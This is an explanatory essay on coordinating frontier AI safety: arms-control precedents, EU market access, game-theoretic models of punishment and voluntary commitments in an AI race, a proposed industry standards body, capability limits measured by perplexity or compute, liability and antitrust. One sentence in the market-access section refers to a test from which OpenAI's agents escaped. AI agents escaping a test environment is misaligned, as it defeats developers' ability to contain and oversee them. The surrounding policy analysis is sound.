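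China's content rules are evidence that a country can regulate its AI developers without ruining its industry. The rules impose work on Chinese developers that foreign ones can mostly avoid, yet Chinese open-weight models have stayed within months of the leading American ones. But this work may burden developers far less than a long pause would. The Chinese government also values control over speech for its own sake, so it would probably keep the rules even if they slowed developers down.

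No agreement yet binds the United States and China, the two leading AI nations. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, found "little sign" in June of an AI arms control agreement between them. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), says that no state or company can manage the risks alone, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral promised mechanisms for shutting models down, and that the French safety group CeSIA said the document lacked teeth. The signers agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits.

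Amodei has ranked possible agreements with rival governments by difficulty, according to ABC News. He considers a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The ranking covers only how hard it would be to get governments to sign, and an earlier ban on biological weapons showed that getting them to comply is a separate problem.

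### A treaty the Soviet Union broke and one that paid

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and banned countries from developing or stockpiling such weapons. The Soviet Union helped write it, signed it, and then secretly expanded its own program until tens of thousands of people worked on it. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that much of the work took place in closed cities missing from most maps. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Russia didn't admit the truth until 1992.

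The convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Soviet biologists later said that fear that America might catch up had led them to put performance ahead of safety. Diplomats spent years drafting a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001, partly because inspectors might expose its companies' secrets. Anthropic gave a similar reason for removing evidence from METR's report.

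Most members of the Biological Weapons Convention seem to have complied with it, perhaps because biological weapons are not very useful to them. A germ can infect the army that releases it. Governments would find it harder to give up advanced AI, which could bring them wealth as well as military power.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 was easier to keep because it changed what countries gained by complying. It phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once used in refrigerators, and restricts members' trade in them with countries outside the treaty. Suppose a country saves 30 by staying out but loses 1 in trade for each trading partner that has joined. On balance, it gains 10 by staying out if 20 partners have joined, but loses 20 if 50 have. Trade restrictions like these turn a prisoner's dilemma into a situation where each country does better by complying once enough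 others comply.

Substitutes for CFCs reduced what countries had to give up under the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, could sell replacements, so a ban threatened its CFC sales more than its business as a whole. Richer members paid for poorer ones to switch. Every country eventually joined, and they have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controls.

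Some producers violated the Montreal Protocol, and the violations were detected from air measurements, without factory inspections. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. A skipped safety test can't be detected this way, and an AI model that is safe but a year behind is a poor substitute for the newest one. In both respects, an AI treaty would be more like the Biological Weapons Convention than the Montreal Protocol.

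### Selling into a strict market

A government can sometimes spread its rules abroad without a treaty by making them a condition of selling to its citizens. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, because companies around the world often follow European Union rules even where no law requires it. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

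Whether a safety rule spreads beyond the market that imposes it depends on how cheaply a developer can make a separate version for that market. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year, including 20 in Europe. If following a European rule everywhere costs 5 and making a separate version for Europe costs 7, the developer follows the rule everywhere. If the separate version costs only 2, only Europeans get the safer product. If every way of complying costs more than 20, the developer leaves Europe.

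Market access works well for spreading pre-release tests, because a developer that tests a model for Europe has also tested it for users elsewhere. A filter on dangerous answers spreads less easily, since the company can switch it on for European users only. Countries use market access in the same way when they inspect foreign ships in their ports.

Europe also has to be willing to use its power, and competition affects Europe too. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, in an amendment the Commission had promoted as a way to make Europe more competitive. The delay left the Commission's powers over general-purpose models in place. In early December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI within weeks. Claims about how much European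 rules can change American developers' practices are still mostly predictions.

Market access works much less well for models with freely downloadable weights. A port can detain a ship because the ship has to dock there, but users in Europe, or in a country with no rules, can download a model from a server anywhere. Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall them, and users can strip out the safeguards. The Commission can still act against companies that host such a model or build it into products sold in Europe. That gives a developer with European customers a reason to comply, but one that gives its weights away and earns nothing in Europe would lose almost nothing by ignoring the rules.

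Strict rules for sellers could even help such a developer by making its competitors slower or more expensive. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) observes that the large American developers are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. The warnings may be sincere, but rules that kept those models out of Western markets would also protect the American developers' sales.

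Control over sales also does not cover what happens before a model is sold, such as the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption puts such testing outside the Commission's authority. A developer could meet every condition for selling in Europe while keeping its most dangerous system in its own laboratory.

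## Which changes would make safe practice competitive?

Rules about sales don't affect a system that a developer keeps in its own laboratory, but anything that slows the developer's research can. Speed determines the outcome in the baseline race model, where fining an unsafe developer a round's earnings made no difference because the prize was worth so much more. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) therefore lets safe developers change their rivals' speed. A safe developer can slow down a rival that has just cut corners, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, or speed up a safe rival by sharing knowledge or staff. Both actions also slow the safe developer somewhat.

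### Slowing rivals down or helping them along

A race in this model takes 100 steps. A safe developer completes 1 step per round and an unsafe one completes 1.5. If punishment slows the unsafe developer by 1 step per round and the safe one by 0.3, the safe developer moves at 0.7 and the unsafe one at 0.5, so the safe developer wins. If punishment slows both by 1, the safe developer stops. The unsafe developer still wins, but needs 198 rounds instead of 67, so the prize is worth only about a third as much per round.

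Even that helps, because by the paper's formula, selection then favors punishers over unsafe developers once the risk of disaster exceeds 0.60, compared with 0.78 for safe developers that don't punish. If punishing takes 1.5 from both, neither finishes, and the threshold falls to 0.33, which is also the risk above which developers earn more when they are all safe. In most social dilemmas, punishment works only if it hurts the offender much more than the punisher. In a race, however, a developer can deter a rival by preventing both from finishing, although its own investors would probably object to this.

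Punishment that is effective and burdens the punisher little creates a different problem, because it makes safe practice prevail at any level of risk. At a risk of 10 per cent, two unsafe developers would each get 67.5 per round, while two safe ones would each get 50. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, since it suppresses innovation that leaves developers better off. As in the baseline model, they leave out harm to the public, so society may still be better off without that innovation.

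Rewards avoid over-regulation but are harder to sustain. If rewarders each give up 1.5 of their own speed to add 3 to a safe rival's, selection favors them over unsafe developers at risks above 0.44. But safe developers that accept help without giving any do better than rewarders and replace them, which allows unsafe developers to return. Punishment works at least as well as rewards in the dilemma zone, except where rewards slow the giver a lot and speed up the receiver by much more.

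The paper recommends rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, and punishment when the risk is clearly high, as with new aircraft or medicines. This advice is hard to apply to frontier AI. Its risk is uncertain, which favors rewards, but in this example two developers that reward each other move 2.5 times as fast as they otherwise would. If safety research can't keep up, the rewards add to the danger.

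### Agreements that bind only their signers

A regulator that doesn't know the risk could let developers decide whether to accept a rule. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds this choice to a model of the race. Before the race starts, each of two developers may offer to work safely, and the agreement takes effect only if both make the offer. A developer that refuses can cut corners without penalty, but if it signs and then cuts corners, the other developer or an outside authority can slow it down.

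Developers that sign a safety agreement work safely with each other but cut corners against a developer that refuses to sign, which takes away the refuser's main advantage. At a disaster risk of 0.5, an unsafe developer gets a payoff of 75 per round against a rival that is always safe, but only 37.5 against a signer, because the signer cuts corners too. Two signers get 50 each, so refusing is no longer the better choice.

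The next table shows the level of risk above which selection favors careful developers that punish, calculated from the model's payoffs for a large prize. Weak punishment reduces the speed of both punisher and offender by 1, while efficient punishment reduces the punisher's speed by only 0.3.

| Careful developers compete with | Weak punishment | Efficient punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe developers, under a blanket penalty | 0.60 | 0 |
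| Refusers, under an agreement | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Cheats, under an agreement | 0.60 | 0 |

The ideal threshold for the developers themselves is 0.33. By that standard, a blanket penalty is too lenient when punishment is weak and too strict when it is efficient. An agreement correctly treats developers who refuse to join in both cases, and nobody has to estimate the risk in advance. Its weakness is that some cheats survived in the simulations when punishment was inefficient. The paper suggests damaging their public reputation as a remedy.

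Some signers in the model keep their promise but leave punishment to others, which is known as second-order free riding. Having an outside authority punish cheats avoids this problem and gave similar results, but the penalty still has to be large enough. Taking 1 from a cheat's speed leaves it slower than a careful rival, while taking 0.5 leaves the two equally fast, and the smaller penalty worked less well in the dilemma zone.

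The agreement depends on signers learning what their partner did in the previous round, which AI companies often can't. It also joins only two developers at a time. If five companies signed on the same terms and a sixth refused, that refusal could release all five from their promises, much as the clauses about competitors in OpenAI's and Google's frameworks might. In this model, an unsafe developer's disaster hurts only that developer, so refusing to sign harms no one else. If the public bears most of the damage, a developer that refuses is risking other people's lives, and the case for binding it by law is much stronger.

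### A self-regulator for AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an authority that could help make safe practice competitive. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a US-led standards body that would examine frontier models before release and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. AI companies would fund it. Technical experts would staff it and the US government would oversee it, according to *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

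Hassabis took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms. Federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join FINRA. FINRA can fine its members or bar them from the business, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A firm that resigned to escape the rules would have to stop trading with the public.

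The companies' own plan lacks that legal backing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the administration. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea. By late September the three companies were planning to go ahead without the government. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and that the companies aim to launch it in late 2026 or early 2027.

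The latest reports, from late September, leave the most important powers undecided:

- **Testing.** The body would set standards for tests before release and certify outside auditors. Its planners hadn't decided whether it should run tests itself, because the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some.
- **Punishment.** Nobody had set out what the body could do to a member that failed a test or refused to take one.
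- **Outsiders.** The planners didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations. Those developers might come under the standards later if their models reached a capability threshold, which the body would define.

The details about testing and outsiders come from 李's Chinese account of The Information's reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. 李 also reports that the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got involved.

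A body like this could still make safe practice more competitive. If it published failed tests, customers could avoid those models, and a regulator could step in, as one did at Peach Bottom after the nuclear industry's own inspectors had failed to get the changes they wanted. But a member that expected to fail an important test could leave. Miranda Bogen, whom Rubio-Licht interviewed, wants a formal way to tell outsiders about failed checks. A bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act, would at least require frontier developers to accept embedded evaluators, and OpenAI supports it. Elon Musk has suggested that rivals, including Chinese companies, test one another's models. Rivals would have the skill and motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them.

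### Limits that rivals can check

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a simpler rule that developers could hold one another to. They would adopt common limits on how capable their models may become, and no developer would cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made a similar case in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, explains that the limits would apply to how far AI may exceed people and could loosen as confidence in safeguards grew.

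If every developer kept to such limits, one that reached a limit early would gain nothing by hurrying further. The quickest way to get ahead would be to develop the safeguards required for the next level.

Pachocki's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For each of N pieces of text, take the probability p that the model gave to what actually came next. Then

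perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln p)

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called the loss. They can measure the loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, well before the model is ready for the usual safety tests.

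OpenAI published its own figures, although Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). On December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures. One developer's disclosure can therefore prompt another's, even though it reveals information to competitors.

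But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, argues that loss makes a poor limit on its own. It misses much of what makes a model capable because it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve scientific problems and write code. A limit on loss would push developers to put more effort into that stage. A company could stop pretraining at the limit, spend ten times as much on reinforcement learning, and produce a far more capable model without breaking its promise.

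Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. A company near the limit would want to score badly, and it could make its model look weaker than it was by choosing training texts that resemble the test less closely. An evaluator can show that a model has an ability by getting the model to use it, but it is much harder to show that a company hasn't hidden one.

Other developers have to be able to see a breach and agree that it is one. If the measure is unreliable, they may punish a company that has done nothing wrong. Suppose each of four developers wrongly appears to break the limit in 10 per cent of release cycles. At least one false alarm occurs in about a third of cycles. If any alarm ends the agreement, its chance of surviving three cycles is 28 per cent.

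Computing power may be easier to check. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log everything their chips do and publish the share that goes to making models more capable. In its example, a slowdown reduces that share from 66 to 20 per cent. Dean and Larsen concede that a determined company could cheat their basic method, but estimate that stricter auditing could hold the error to about 6 per cent. A company might then still hide a small overrun, but it could not hide using 40 per cent after promising 20.

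This moves the argument to what counts as making a model more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects, and on which reasonable experts would mostly agree. When in doubt, they would count an activity towards the limit. Even a perfect definition would leave a gap because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips, so a METR staff member quoted by Mowshowitz prefers perplexity as a measure to computing power alone. A developer would find it harder to evade both measures than either one.

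### Making developers pay for public harm

Liability can give developers a reason to test even if rivals can't detect a skipped test before an accident. In the earlier table of developers A and B, a developer gains 1 by skipping a test, even though the public might lose 50. If the developer expected a court to make it pay just 2, or 4 per cent of that loss, it would do better to test.

Liability is a weaker deterrent against large, rare disasters. The same average loss of 50 could come from a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing 50,000 units of damage. A company worth 500 can pay no more than 500, so its expected payment is at most 0.5, and it still gains by skipping the test. Developers in a short race also have reason to discount liability because a lawsuit can take years, and the winner may already have the prize by then.

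Compulsory insurance can extend liability beyond what a company owns. If the law required 2,000 of cover before release, an insurer would have to charge about 2 more for the untested model, a thousandth of 2,000. That extra charge is enough to make testing worthwhile, and the developer would pay it up front rather than after a disaster. The insurer would also want to inspect the company's precautions, as the nuclear plants' mutual insurer does when it reads their safety grades.

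But the public would still bear more than nine tenths of the damage in this example. Insurers set premiums from past claims, and there have been no claims for AI catastrophes. They also rely on accidents happening to different customers at different times, whereas one flaw in a widely used model could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day. Anthropic has warned investors that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to pay. If a disaster killed everyone, no one would be left to pay or collect damages. For harm on that scale, a penalty deters only if it comes before the accident, for example when a regulator refuses to let a company train or release a model.

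Buyers can also act before an accident, and they don't have to prove who caused any harm. Suppose the model in the table is worth 10 and buyers who provide a fifth of that insist on a test. A developer that skips the test loses 2 in sales, which is more than the 1 it gains by skipping it. A large hospital group or government department could write the requirement into its contracts if it trusted whoever certified the test.

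However, buyers mostly protect themselves. A hospital has good reason to pay for accurate answers about its patients, but little commercial reason to pay to reduce the risk that a stranger will use the same model to make a weapon. Some buyers want fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

### When a safety rule becomes a cartel

Barriers that keep reckless newcomers from undermining a safety norm also protect established companies from competition. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* that critics suspect the leading developers of seeking that protection in their recent proposals. 李 reports a similar worry that the planned standards body could shut out competitors, especially developers of open models.

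Companies have misused safety standards in this way before. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association considered a proposal to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, in its model code for buildings. Steel producers, who stood to lose sales to the new product, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal. They argued that plastic would give off toxic fumes in a fire. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390, and in 1988 the Supreme Court upheld an antitrust judgment against the largest maker of steel conduit.

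Antitrust law could also stop a sincere agreement. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it said, low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger, and AI companies might offer a similar defense. Frontier developers that agreed to delay their models, or to punish one that didn't, would therefore take a legal risk. Mills describes a bipartisan bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. That would let companies warn one another, but it would not obviously cover a joint slowdown.

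Pachocki's proposal may reduce the legal risk, because each company would adopt the limits individually. But nobody would have agreed to enforce them, and a court might still infer a secret agreement if every company stopped at the same point. A law requiring the delay would be safer for the companies and would bind outsiders too. Without such a law, a public agency could supervise the standards body, as the SEC supervises FINRA.

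Supporters of joint rules can also answer that capability thresholds spare small companies whose models are far from dangerous. This is fair if the threshold is based on danger, but the leading developers would have a large say in setting it. They could put it just below the level that a cheaper rival was about to reach.

A slowdown in research also need not reduce what customers can buy. In Dean and Larsen's example, making models more capable takes 66 per cent of computing power if there is no slowdown, which leaves at most 34 per cent for serving customers. With a slowdown, customers get 51 per cent. A cartel usually raises prices by restricting supply, whereas this arrangement would increase the supply of existing models. However, customers would wait longer for better models, and they might lose the benefit of a new competitor that could have caught up.

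A rule can be useful even if its supporters have a commercial motive. The steel producers might have been right about the fumes, and the association could have tested their claim by burning some plastic. An AI standards body could publish its evidence, give outsiders seats on its committees and apply the same tests to everyone. If a cheap open-weight model passed those tests, including tests of what users could do after removing its safeguards, its developer should be free to sell it on the same terms as Anthropic or OpenAI.
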